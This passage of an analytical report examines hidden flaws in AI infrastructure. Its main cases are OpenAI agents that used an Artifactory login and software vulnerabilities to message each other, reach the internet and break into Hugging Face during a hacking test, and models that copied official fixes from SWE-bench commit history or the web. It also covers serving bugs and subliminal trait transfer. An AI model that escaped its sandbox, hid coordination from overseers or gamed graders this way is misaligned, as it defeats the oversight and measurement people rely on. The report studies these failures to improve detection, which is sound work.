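| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time, one OpenAI team sees messages and forbidden internet access | 14 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the hacking test but let the test continue | 46 |
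| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after Artifactory stops working | 54 |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | 57 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 60–62 |
| 19 July | Another alert leads to a wider investigation | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 69 |

### How old were the sandbox flaws?

The 69 days are how long the misuse went unrecognised, not how old the flaws were. One flaw was in OpenAI's own set-up, where many sandboxes shared a single Artifactory login that let them write files as well as read them. Agents could therefore build the first message board without breaking into anything. OpenAI doesn't say when it introduced the login. Agents were writing files by 20 April and OpenAI began removing the login from new sandboxes on 5 July, so the flaw probably lasted at least 76 days.

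The others were vulnerabilities in Artifactory. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that they were previously unknown, but does not say when they entered the code. JFrog also lists the versions each vulnerability affects. The entry that best matches the flaw that agents used in June to become administrators covers every version before 7.146.27 and gives no first affected version. Taken literally, that range includes a version available by December 2021, which would make the flaw more than four and a half years old. But JFrog may have left the range open because it did not test old versions. An age of several years would be normal for a vulnerability in ordinary software.

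Repair was much faster than detection. According to JFrog, OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But a patch only covers known vulnerabilities. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet by another route.

### Why didn't the warnings reach the right people?

OpenAI's staff saw part of the problem three times before 19 July. The team that noticed the messages in late May evidently did not set off a company-wide response. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, the leaders of the response either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered, and they treated the problem as a break-in to one service. Their team removed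 credentials, blocked the known weak points and rebuilt the service, which also cleared the message board.

OpenAI is still reviewing why this happened. It is writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or allow it to restart, which suggests that such rules were missing. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. A researcher might see an incident as a model cheating on a task, while a security engineer sees the same incident as a compromised server, and neither would necessarily think to tell the other.

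The warnings were probably easier to dismiss because signs of hacking are normal during a test of hacking ability, so the June alert may have looked like expected behavior. The scale of training may also have hidden the first messages. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) points out that a developer presumably runs thousands of such tasks at once and could miss a few agents leaving notes on a package server.

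OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and the one on 27 June did not stop the test.

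Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in.

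The account of May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to investigate independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they were to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes all three earlier warnings.

### Effects on the model and its test results

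The sandbox flaws probably changed the model behind most of the break-in, an experimental one that OpenAI never meant to release. It was being trained while agents had access to the message board and the internet. In a training run that contributed to it, agents searched increasingly often for hidden files and weaknesses in their environment. OpenAI found that training had reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in the hacking test. On 25 July the company stopped training and running the model and others derived from it.

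The flaws also made the test results unreliable. In ExploitGym, a model must break into a program and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. Agents with internet access could learn how to work out the flag without doing the task, and OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the cheating had gone unnoticed, correct flags for those tasks could have looked like a sudden advance in hacking ability.

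Many agents went on attacking Hugging Face for days when they already had all they needed, because they had read online that the grader also checked how a model obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not contain that check. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customer data.

### SWE-bench left the answers in the history

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 programming problems that the developers of 12 Python projects have already solved. The model receives a project's code as it was just before the fix and has to repair it. The harness then runs the project's own tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these problems.

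To prepare a problem, the harness downloaded the project with its whole history, set the files back to the old version and removed the link to the online copy. None of these steps deleted the later commits, so a model that searched the history could find the official fix and copy it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own AI tests, raised this possibility in July 2025. While repackaging the problems to take up less disk space, one of its engineers noticed that a model might be able to reach later versions of the code. The engineer thought this was unlikely to matter with the models of the time, and left the version history in place because the new packages had to match the originals.

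By September, users had found records of models doing this. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that later versions of the software had already fixed the bug and that it should apply the same fix. SWE-bench's developers said they had thought their code hid the later versions. They had read many records of earlier attempts, but only recent models had started to use the loophole.

SWE-bench introduced this type of harness, which runs each problem in its own container, on 27 June 2024, according to its release notes. If the harness prepared problems the same way from the start, the flaw was about 14 months old when users reported it. It was dormant for much of that time because few models searched the repository history, which contained the answers.

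### Which SWE-bench scores are in doubt?

The flaw casts some doubt on every score from a model that could run commands in those containers. SWE-bench's developers said it had affected a tiny fraction of attempts, but they had searched only quickly and had no automatic way to check old records.

In November, SWE-bench (2025) published a broader check that compared submitted solutions with the official ones. On Verified, an average of 6.7% of a submission's solutions contained the official fix word for word, ignoring comments. The highest figure was 13%, except for one submission at 78.7%, which was apparently caused by an upload mistake. That submission's file contained 1,736 extra answers that nobody had scored, and most of them were probably copies of the official fixes. Only 16 of its 500 scored answers matched.

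The check makes wholesale copying very unlikely. It counts some innocent matches, since there may be only one sensible way to correct a single line. It would also miss a model that read the official fix and rewrote it in its own way, so scores could still be a few percentage points too high. That matters when models have similar scores, and the best score on Verified rose by only six points in the six months to February 2026.

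SWE-bench removed the later commits from its containers and did further cleanup in early 2026, but older copies kept the flaw. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, was still using such copies for tests in 2026. A second AI model examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a newer test of the same kind. Opus had searched the commit history for the fix in 9% of the attempts and had found the fix on the web in 57%.

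Jain then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Most of Opus 4.8's drop probably came from losing the web, which it had used far more often than the history. But the comparison with Opus 4.6 suggests that a flaw can become more serious while the code stays the same, since the original harness barely inflated the older model's score but badly inflated the newer one's.

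### Tests that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified had another flaw, which made scores too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

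These problems had been in SWE-bench Verified for 18 months. Three experts had reviewed each one to remove faults of this kind before the benchmark's release in August 2024. The tests are older and come from the original SWE-bench of 2023.

The 82 problems make up 16% of Verified. If the rest were sound, a model that solved all of them and failed the faulty ones would score 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But models were passing some of the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details of a later version of the software. The training data of every leading model OpenAI tested contained some of the problems or solutions. Scores near 84% therefore partly reflected memorization. Because faulty tests lowered the scores and leaked answers raised them, the totals could look believable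 despite both errors.

Other faults have no published dates. Comments in the code for SWE-bench's *Harness API* explain several safeguards against false passes. One stops a submission that causes the key tests to be skipped from counting as a complete success, and another does the same for some submissions whose tests never start.

All these flaws affected how models were measured but did not change the models themselves. However, developers also use problems taken from public code for reinforcement learning. If the code's history contains the answers, the harness flaw becomes a flaw in the reward.

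### Three overlapping bugs in Anthropic's serving system

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation, and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives some of the dates.

| Bug | Models affected | Dates in 2025 |
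|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| The same wrong setting | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler fault affected the choice of tokens | Mainly Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks, from late August |

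The first bug affected few requests until 29 August, but in its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the bug began.

The bugs were hard to count because they overlapped. On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had found and fixed two of them. Three days later, it discovered that the second had also affected another model, Opus 3. In its final explanation on 17 September, it described three bugs and credited detailed user reports with helping to find them.

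### A compiler fault behind a workaround

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving code then chooses among the most likely ones. The fault was in the compiler for TPUs, Google's AI chips. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, and this fault affected the step that quickly finds the most likely tokens. If that step drops the most likely token, the answer can contain a strange word even though the model calculated the probabilities correctly.

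An earlier workaround for a related problem had been masking the fault, which began to affect answers after Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround. The fault had therefore existed for longer than the two weeks in which it produced bad output. Any workaround can hide other faults, and an engineer who removes it after fixing the original problem may not know about them.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

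Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, and each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on each kind, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. At first, the problem looked like normal variation. Anthropic later planned to make its quality tests more sensitive and run them in more places, which suggests where the tests had fallen short. It also planned to build better tools for investigating complaints without compromising users' privacy.

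A test can miss a bug that ruins only a few answers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of the questions right on a 500-question test. Chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about nine questions. A bug that ruins 1% of answers would lower its score by about four questions, which nobody would notice. A bug that affects 16% of answers and ruins half of those would lower it by 32, which should stand out, but only if someone runs the test on the affected servers while the bug is active, so a model that passed its tests before 5 August could still give bad answers on 31 August.

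Unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, may be a better remedy than more quality tests. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests. Anthropic's published demonstration of the compiler bug only printed the results, so a person had to notice that they were wrong. A unit test could have compared the fast method of picking tokens with a slower, exact one and reported any difference automatically.

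The three bugs changed the output users received but not the models' weights, so fixing them ended the problem for new requests but could not correct anything people had already saved. For example, a researcher who tested Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's servers on 31 August may have published a score that was too low.

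## How many models could one hidden flaw affect?

If a developer replaces the code it uses for every new model once a year on average, a hidden flaw in that code could affect about five releases. A flaw that lasted as long as the average recorded Linux bug would affect 12 or 13 releases, and one that lasted as long as the average vulnerability would affect about 25. No AI developer has published the lifetimes of its own flaws, so these estimates apply figures from ordinary software to AI code.

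| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time between major releases | About two months | Measured: release dates at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Mean lifetime of a vulnerability | 4.1 years in 11 projects; 2.1 years in Chromium | Borrowed from open-source software |
| Lifetime of a Linux bug | Mean 2.1 years; median 0.7 years | Borrowed from open-source software |
| Median life of a line of code | 1.3 or 3.0 years, depending on what counts as its end | Borrowed from open-source software |
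| How often a developer replaces its training code | Once a year on average | Assumed |
| Share of releases that use the faulty code | All | Assumed |
| New silent flaws | Two a month | Assumed |

### Are silent AI flaws more like bugs or vulnerabilities?

One can reasonably compare latent flaws in AI code with ordinary bugs. Unlike a dormant vulnerability, a flaw like the one in BLOOM's gradient clipping acts throughout training. It leaves traces in the weights, the logs and sometimes the model's answers, and many people at an AI developer look at those. Users noticed Anthropic's serving bugs within weeks because the answers were visibly worse.

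But traces help only if someone recognises them. A loss of 2.50 looks normal even when the correct figure is 2.09, and a grader that can read the chain of thought may still return sensible scores. As with most vulnerabilities, someone has to suspect the code and check it. Vulnerabilities may be easier to find, because many security researchers look for them for a living, whereas outsiders can't check a company's private training code for errors like a badly calculated average.

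Linux bugs are therefore a fair guide to flaws that make a model obviously worse, while vulnerabilities are a better guide to flaws that leave everything looking normal. The Linux data also give some support for the longer figure, the 4.1-year average for vulnerabilities, because the hard bugs last 4.3 years on average in the two-group calculation that fits Qu's bugs. Chromium is a useful middle case because a large company leads its development and tests it heavily.

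| Comparison | Mean lifetime | Still present after one year | Still present after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in 11 projects | 4.1 years | 78% | 30% |
| Chromium vulnerabilities | 2.1 years | 62% | 9% |
| All recorded Linux bugs | 2.1 years | 43% | 13.5% |

The vulnerability percentages come from the exponential curve, and the Linux bug percentages come from Qu's counts. If 100 silent flaws entered a developer's code today and lasted as long as vulnerabilities do, 78 would still be there in a year, after about six more releases.

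### From years to releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.8, three releases later, on 28 May 2026, an average of one new Opus every 62 days. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 in 133 days, with two releases in between, an average of one every 44 days. Assuming one new model every two months is therefore cautious, especially as the Opus figure leaves out Anthropic's other models.

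A bug that lasts 2.1 years, or 25 months, can affect 12 or 13 releases. The median Linux bug lasts only 0.7 years, or just over eight months, which is long enough to affect about four. The median describes a typical bug, but adding up the effects of many bugs requires the mean. In the two-group calculation, an easy bug affects about three releases and a hard one about 26. Hard bugs are 43% of the total but account for 88% of the cases in which a bug affects a release.

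Anthropic's larger reward-code error provides a rough check on the conversion. It lasted at most about five months, which converts to two or three releases, and it affected three models. But one case with only an upper limit on its duration can't confirm the method.

These counts assume each training run copies the code at the start. If runs pick up changes as they go, a flaw also affects any model already in training when someone introduces it. For runs that last three months, this adds one or two releases to every count, which matters most for short-lived flaws. But a flaw in code that only a third of releases use would affect a third as many.

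Successive releases may also share some of their training. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, reports that developers increasingly improve models through continuous, incremental updates. If new versions start from their predecessors' weights, a flaw in one training run could affect several releases, even if the developer fixed the code after that run.

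### How many flaws are hidden at once?

If a developer adds flaws at a steady rate, the number in its code eventually levels off at the number added per month multiplied by their mean lifetime in months. A developer that adds two silent flaws a month that last an average of 49 months (4.1 years) will eventually have about 98 in its code. At Chromium's mean of 25 months, it will have about 50.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many bugs the Linux kernel contains at once. Qu found 11,090 bugs that developers had introduced in 2022, or 924 a month. Multiplying that rate by 25.2 months gives about 23,300 bugs. The true number is probably much higher, because her count leaves out every bug without a tagged fix.

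New code takes years to reach its eventual number of flaws. In the example with 98 flaws, code that a developer started writing three years ago would have about 51 by now.

Successive models would share most of their flaws. If the code has 98 flaws, the developer adds about four and removes about four in the two months between releases, so a new model shares about 94 with the previous one. Comparing the two models would reveal little about those 94.

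### Flaws that disappear before anyone finds them

Developers sometimes remove a flaw unknowingly when they delete or rewrite the code that contains it. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a Linux vulnerability that made the kernel free the same memory twice. A developer introduced it in 2015, and about a year later a general clean-up happened to remove it, though nobody labelled the flaw a security problem. Six months after that, a commit that added new functions brought it back, and developers fixed it within a month.

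Detection and replacement are what statisticians call competing risks, since whichever comes first ends the flaw's life. If both happen at constant rates, the calculation is simple:

mean lifetime = 1 / (detection rate + replacement rate)

share that vanishes unnoticed = replacement rate / (detection rate + replacement rate)

Suppose detection alone would take 4.1 years on average (a rate of 0.24 per year) and the developer replaces its code once a year on average (a rate of 1 per year). A flaw then lasts an average of 1 / 1.24, or about 0.8 years. Replacement removes about 80% of flaws (1 / 1.24) without anyone learning of them.

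The average flaw now affects about five releases instead of 25, and a developer that adds two flaws a month has about 19 in its code instead of 98. But for every ten flaws the developer finds, about 41 others disappear from the code without being found. The models trained with those flaws remain unchanged, and the developer has no reason to retest them or to write a test that would keep the same mistake from coming back, as the mistake in Linux did.

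Evidence from ordinary software suggests that code is replaced less often than once a year. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) tracked 32.5 million lines of code in 120 TypeScript projects. Half of the lines lasted no more than 1.3 years if moving or rewriting a line counts as its end, but the figure rises to 3.0 years if only deletion counts. Deletion is usually the better measure for flaws, because renaming a variable or moving a function to another file is likely to leave a flaw in place. The 3.0-year figure is probably a little too long, since Gurov's program detected only about three in four deletions.

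The table shows how much the estimate depends on the replacement rate. Every row uses a detection time of 4.1 years, and the middle rows are based on lines disappearing at a constant rate.

| Replacement of code | Basis | Mean lifetime of a flaw | Releases affected | Vanish unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Assumed | 4.1 years | 25 | 0% |
| Half of lines deleted within 3.0 years | Borrowed | 2.1 years | 12 or 13 | 49% |
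| Half of lines moved, rewritten or deleted within 1.3 years | Borrowed | 1.3 years | 8 | 69% |
| Once a year on average | Assumed | 0.8 years | 5 | 80% |

Some code can also be older than the average replacement rate suggests. Gurov found that about a quarter of lines disappeared with their whole file or in a large edit, usually because of a decision about a feature or module rather than about the line. Another 46% had not changed by the end of the study. Suppose a developer replaces half of its code 1.9 times a year and the other half once in ten years. The average rate is still once a year, but if flaws are spread evenly, their mean lifetime is 1.7 years, or about ten releases.

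The figure of 4.1 years also understates how long detection alone would take. It comes from projects whose developers were also deleting and rewriting code, so a vulnerability could enter the data only if someone found it before it disappeared. If detection alone took twice as long, the mean lifetime of a vulnerability in code that developers replace once a year would rise only from 0.8 to 0.9 years, but the share of vulnerabilities that disappear unnoticed would rise from 80% to 89%.

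### Do AI developers rewrite their code faster?

Some AI companies rewrite some of their code quickly. In Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny says that no part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, existed six months earlier. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that he added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000 in thirty days. If training code had a mean life of six months, a flaw in it would last about 0.45 years on average and affect about three releases, but 89% of flaws would disappear without anyone noticing them.

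However, Claude Code is a product, and Cherny describes changing it repeatedly in response to users. Engineers have less reason to change a training library that seems to work, and a change can disrupt many other people's experiments. For this reason, Hugging Face's maintainers initially declined to correct the gradient-accumulation error in every model. Parts of an AI company's code could therefore be much older than its products.

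Rapid rewriting also gives developers more chances to introduce flaws. A company that cuts the mean lifetime from 4.1 to 0.8 years but adds flaws five times as fast will have about as many hidden flaws as before. Each model will still be affected by about as many flaws, although each flaw will affect fewer models.

### Do fewer readers make flaws last longer?

Qu thinks old code with few active reviewers is one reason some Linux bugs last so long. In her data, someone other than the person who introduced the bug fixed it in 70% of cases. Anyone can read the Linux kernel's code, but only employees can read an AI company's training code, and perhaps only a handful of them know a given part well. The detection rate may therefore be lower than in open-source projects, though nobody has measured it.

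AI reviewers might make up for the missing human reviewers. In Fortune's *Anthropic Claude Code creator* (2026), Cherny says that Anthropic has several Claude agents review code from different perspectives and that "we catch pretty much every bug". He gives no figures to support this, and a team that counts the bugs its reviewers catch still doesn't know how many silent flaws they miss.

### Why have most known AI flaws lasted only months?

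The reward-code flaws that companies have dated lasted five months at most. This could be because AI developers find flaws quickly or because their code is young, since no flaw can be older than its project. If a developer began writing its reward code two years ago and finds flaws as slowly as open-source developers find vulnerabilities, the flaws it finds today will be 11 months old on average. If it began a year ago, the average will be about six months.

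Frequent rewriting has the same effect, because people can find a flaw only before rewriting removes it. With yearly replacement, the flaws people find will have lasted 0.8 years on average, even if finding a flaw would take an average of 4.1 years without replacement.

Some flaws in older code have lasted for years. The gradient-accumulation error lasted at least three years in widely used libraries, and one of the Artifactory vulnerabilities that OpenAI's agents exploited may have been more than four years old. The short lifetimes in reward code are therefore weak evidence that developers find such flaws quickly. They show that some flaws are found within months, which is expected under any of the lifetimes in the tables.

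### Flaws passed on to later models

Fixing the code may not end a flaw's influence if later models learn from the output of earlier ones. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, probably picked up the goblin habit this way. OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers in that personality, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in other answers, so even ordinary output could carry the habit into later training data.

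Redwood Research is moderately concerned that this kind of reuse will make problems hard to fix. A developer can filter out text that mentions goblins, but some traits may pass through text that never mentions them.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls or broadly harmful behaviour, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers picked up the trait, even after the researchers had removed every reference to it. They call this subliminal learning. The trait passed between them only when both models came from the same base model (the model as it was before the experiment's training) or from base models that behaved alike. The researchers cautioned that traits such as a favourite animal are simplistic, Nature Asia reports.

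Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait survives more than one such step. They trained a small open model to prefer owls and had it write 30,000 number sequences. They discarded any that contained words, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy wrote the numbers for the next, and the process continued for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the model trained to prefer owls mentioned them every time. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the large initial drop, the rate fell by an average of only about a tenth of its value per generation.

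Ten generations would take 20 months if each were a commercial release. This extrapolation is probably too pessimistic, since real developers mix model-written text with a lot of other data, which might dilute a trait. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three chains because the first model wrote many usable sequences. In another chain, the filter removed almost all of the first model's output and the trait disappeared.

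Researchers disagree about how widely subliminal learning occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so it may matter less to developers who do the same. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found almost none in the Ministral model. By contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) presents evidence that the two models need not share their starting weights, training data, size or architecture.

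An inherited trait can also be hard to detect. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system message, their tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the models' internal activity was still shifted in the first model's direction. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's internal shift to the original model, it began to mention owls even without the system message. A developer who tested only the tenth-generation models' answers without the system message would have concluded that the trait was gone. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to cover the origins of a model and its training data as well as its behaviour.

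## Which technical checks find hidden flaws sooner?

In published tests, the fastest checks for silent flaws in training code compare the code with a trusted version of the same calculation or with rules learned from runs that worked correctly. Both can detect a flaw within a step or two, while the loss curve still looks normal. The simplest check for reward code is to read what the grader receives, which works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures, has found thousands of bugs in Linux but has not visibly shortened the lifetimes of Linux vulnerabilities. This comparison slightly favors the training checks, because researchers tried them mostly on errors they already knew about, whereas fuzzing's record comes from years of real use.

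### Fuzzing

A modern fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of a program, alters them slightly and runs the program on the altered versions. Open-source projects began using these fuzzers widely around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average vulnerability lifetime to rise at first, as fuzzers found very old flaws, and then fall well below its earlier level, as they caught new flaws early. They compared Linux memory errors, the usual targets of fuzzing, with other Linux vulnerabilities. They found neither change, and both groups followed the same trend.

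One explanation is that fuzzers keep reaching old code for the first time. Andrey Konovalov used Syzkaller, the main Linux fuzzer, to find batches of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and 2019. Other researchers then used a different tool to find more in kernel versions that had already been fuzzed extensively. Two of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities with known origins were USB flaws that Syzkaller found after more than 13 years. Discoveries like these could keep the average lifetime high for a long time.

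The data also leave out most bugs that fuzzers find. Developers had fixed more than 3,000 bugs found by Syzkaller, but most never received a CVE. Fuzzing may therefore have shortened the lifetimes of many bugs that do not appear in the vulnerability data.

### When can a fuzzer find a bug at all?

In *SyzRetrospector*, Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian studied Syzbot, a Google service that has run the fuzzer Syzkaller on Linux continuously since 2017. For each of 695 bugs, they rebuilt old versions of the fuzzer and the kernel to find the earliest day on which Syzbot could have found it. 68% of the bugs had existed for some time before the fuzzer could find them, and 40% had existed for more than 258 days. For bugs older than Syzbot, the delay is counted only from July 2017, so the real delays were longer.

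| What brought the bug within reach | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Nothing; Syzbot could have found it from the start | 31.5% |
| An ordinary change to the kernel | 23.3% |
| A new or updated description of the kernel functions to test | 20.6% |
| The repair of another bug that had blocked the way | 13.8% |
| Another change to the fuzzer | 10.5% |
| A new or improved sanitizer, which makes silent errors cause a crash | 0.3% |

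The last figure understates the value of sanitizers, which helped find 42% of the bugs. Most sanitizers were already in place when Syzbot started, so few bugs became detectable later because a sanitizer was added.

One of these bugs resembles a silent failure in training code. From February 2015, the kernel could send certain USB requests in the wrong direction. The fuzzer could trigger this error, but the request failed without producing anything for it to report. In May 2021 a developer added a warning for the mismatch, and Syzbot found the bug two days later.

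Extra computing power wouldn't have helped Syzbot find bugs while they were out of its reach. Bursey and colleagues found no correlation between how long a bug was out of reach and how long Syzbot then took to find it. In a separate experiment with 39 bugs, they increased the number of virtual machines running the fuzzer from five to 20, which cut the time needed to find three-quarters of the bugs from 44 hours to 12. This speedup applies only to bugs the fuzzer can already detect. The main study also left out bugs that were hard to reproduce, many of them race conditions, so it provides little evidence about the bugs that are hardest to find.

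A fuzzer has the same limitation with training code. It could feed texts of random lengths to a loss calculation for years without reporting the gradient-accumulation error, unless the test also calculated the loss for the whole batch at once.

### Human reviewers

Qu (2026), in *Who Writes the Bugs?*, identified 117 "super-reviewers" among the people who had fixed the Linux bugs in her data. The bugs they fixed had existed for 1.1 years on average, compared with 2.1 years for all bugs. She estimates that sending risky changes to these people first would shorten the lifetimes of bugs in those changes by 20–30%.

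The comparison is partly circular. Qu defines a super-reviewer as someone who has fixed at least 100 bugs with an average lifetime at least 20% below the overall mean, so the group is bound to look fast. If bug lifetimes follow the two-group calculation, about one in ten people who fixed 100 randomly chosen bugs would qualify by chance.

Chris Wilson's 1,242 fixes came an average of half a year after the bugs were introduced, which luck cannot explain. But Wilson was a lead developer of Intel's graphics driver, where automatic testing is strong and bugs last only about 1.4 years on average. A fairer test would compare people who work on the same code.

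Qu also found that bugs fixed by their own author lasted 0.88 years on average, while those fixed by someone else lasted 2.59 years. She concludes that developers should keep long-term responsibility for their code, but early discovery could also explain the difference. A bug found within weeks often goes back to its author, who is still working on that code, whereas the author of a ten-year-old bug may have left.

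Review catches many bugs before code enters the project, and those bugs never appear in Qu's data. Her figures therefore can't show how much review shortens bug lifetimes, and she notes that they probably understate its value.

### Automatic vulnerability detectors

*Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues) tested five detectors that use machine learning to recognise vulnerabilities without running the program. All 2,402 test cases were vulnerabilities that took at least a year to reach a public vulnerability database after their first trace appeared on the code-hosting site GitHub. Together, the detectors caught 1,059, or 44%. About half of the cases contained nothing that any of the detectors could read, often because the code was in an unsupported language. The detectors caught 87% of the 1,213 cases that at least one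 of them could read.

Their false alarms make that figure much less useful:

| Detector | What it reads | Vulnerable cases flagged | Clean cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemVul | Bug reports | 77% | 50% |
| VulCurator | Bug reports paired with code changes | 52% | 46% |
| PatchRNN | Code changes and their descriptions | 67% | 81% |
| DeepDFA | Source code | 82% | 96% |
| LineVul | Source code | 45% | 99% |

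Three of the five flagged clean cases more often than vulnerable ones. This is partly due to the test's design. LineVul's clean cases contained about ten functions each and its vulnerable cases only three or four, so a clean case probably offered more chances for a false alarm. Even so, a developer who relied on LineVul would have to check almost everything by hand.

Many of these vulnerabilities were not hidden from developers. In a sample of 94, the median time from report to patch was nine days, and the most common cause of delay was late publication. MemVul was the best at telling vulnerable cases from clean ones, but it works from bug reports, which exist only after someone has noticed a problem. The study is therefore weak evidence about finding silent flaws in private training code. The detectors are also much more limited than the AI agents that now search code.

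### Rules learned from healthy training runs

TrainCheck compares a training run with invariants, conditions that must always hold if the code is correct. Jiang and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, give the example that a step of the optimizer should actually change the model's weights. Engineers could write such rules by hand, but training code changes too quickly for them to keep up. TrainCheck instead learns rules from programs that presumably work, such as the official examples for a training library:

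1. It runs the healthy programs and records which functions they call and how the model and optimizer change.
2. It uses templates to propose rules, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this call always happens during that one".
3. It sorts the recorded cases into those where a proposed rule held and those where it failed.
4. It looks for a condition that separates the two groups, and discards the rule if it finds none.
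5. In a new training run, it watches only the calls and values that the chosen rules mention, and reports any violation.

The fourth step let TrainCheck detect the gradient-clipping flaw from BLOOM's training. When a model is split across GPUs, most weights should differ between GPUs. In a healthy run, the rule that two GPUs have equal weights failed 38 times for every time it held, so a simple statistical filter would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the rule always held for weights marked as unsplit, which include the layer norms.

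Jiang and colleagues learned this rule from a run on two GPUs and then tested it on a reproduction of the flaw. Clipping first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third. BLOOM's developers had taken ten days to notice the mismatch in their original run.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real training errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one step of the fault taking effect, including a data loader whose workers all used the same random numbers. Alarms based on loss, accuracy and gradient size caught only two, both in models that had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed a program that stopped training early because it had miscounted the steps, and a fault in a function that saves the model. It does not track ordinary numbers such as a step count, or temporary variables inside a function.

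If a check caught 90% of new silent flaws immediately and the rest still lasted 4.1 years, the mean lifetime would fall to about five months. TrainCheck would probably catch less than 90% of unknown flaws, because its test set contained only errors that someone had already found and explained.

The researchers also report six previously unknown bugs whose symptoms users had already described on GitHub. The team chose unresolved reports, reproduced the problems, and used the violated rules to trace the causes. TrainCheck sped up the diagnosis of these bugs rather than their first discovery.

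### False alarms and cost

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 63 programs without known bugs. Its false-alarm rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar programs, and below 5% when it had learned from two or three.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce a lot of alarms. Six example programs yielded about 3,000 rules, so if 2% of them misfired, engineers would have 60 false alarms to investigate. The researchers therefore cut the list to 100 rules, favouring those for functions that are less thoroughly tested or more likely to change.

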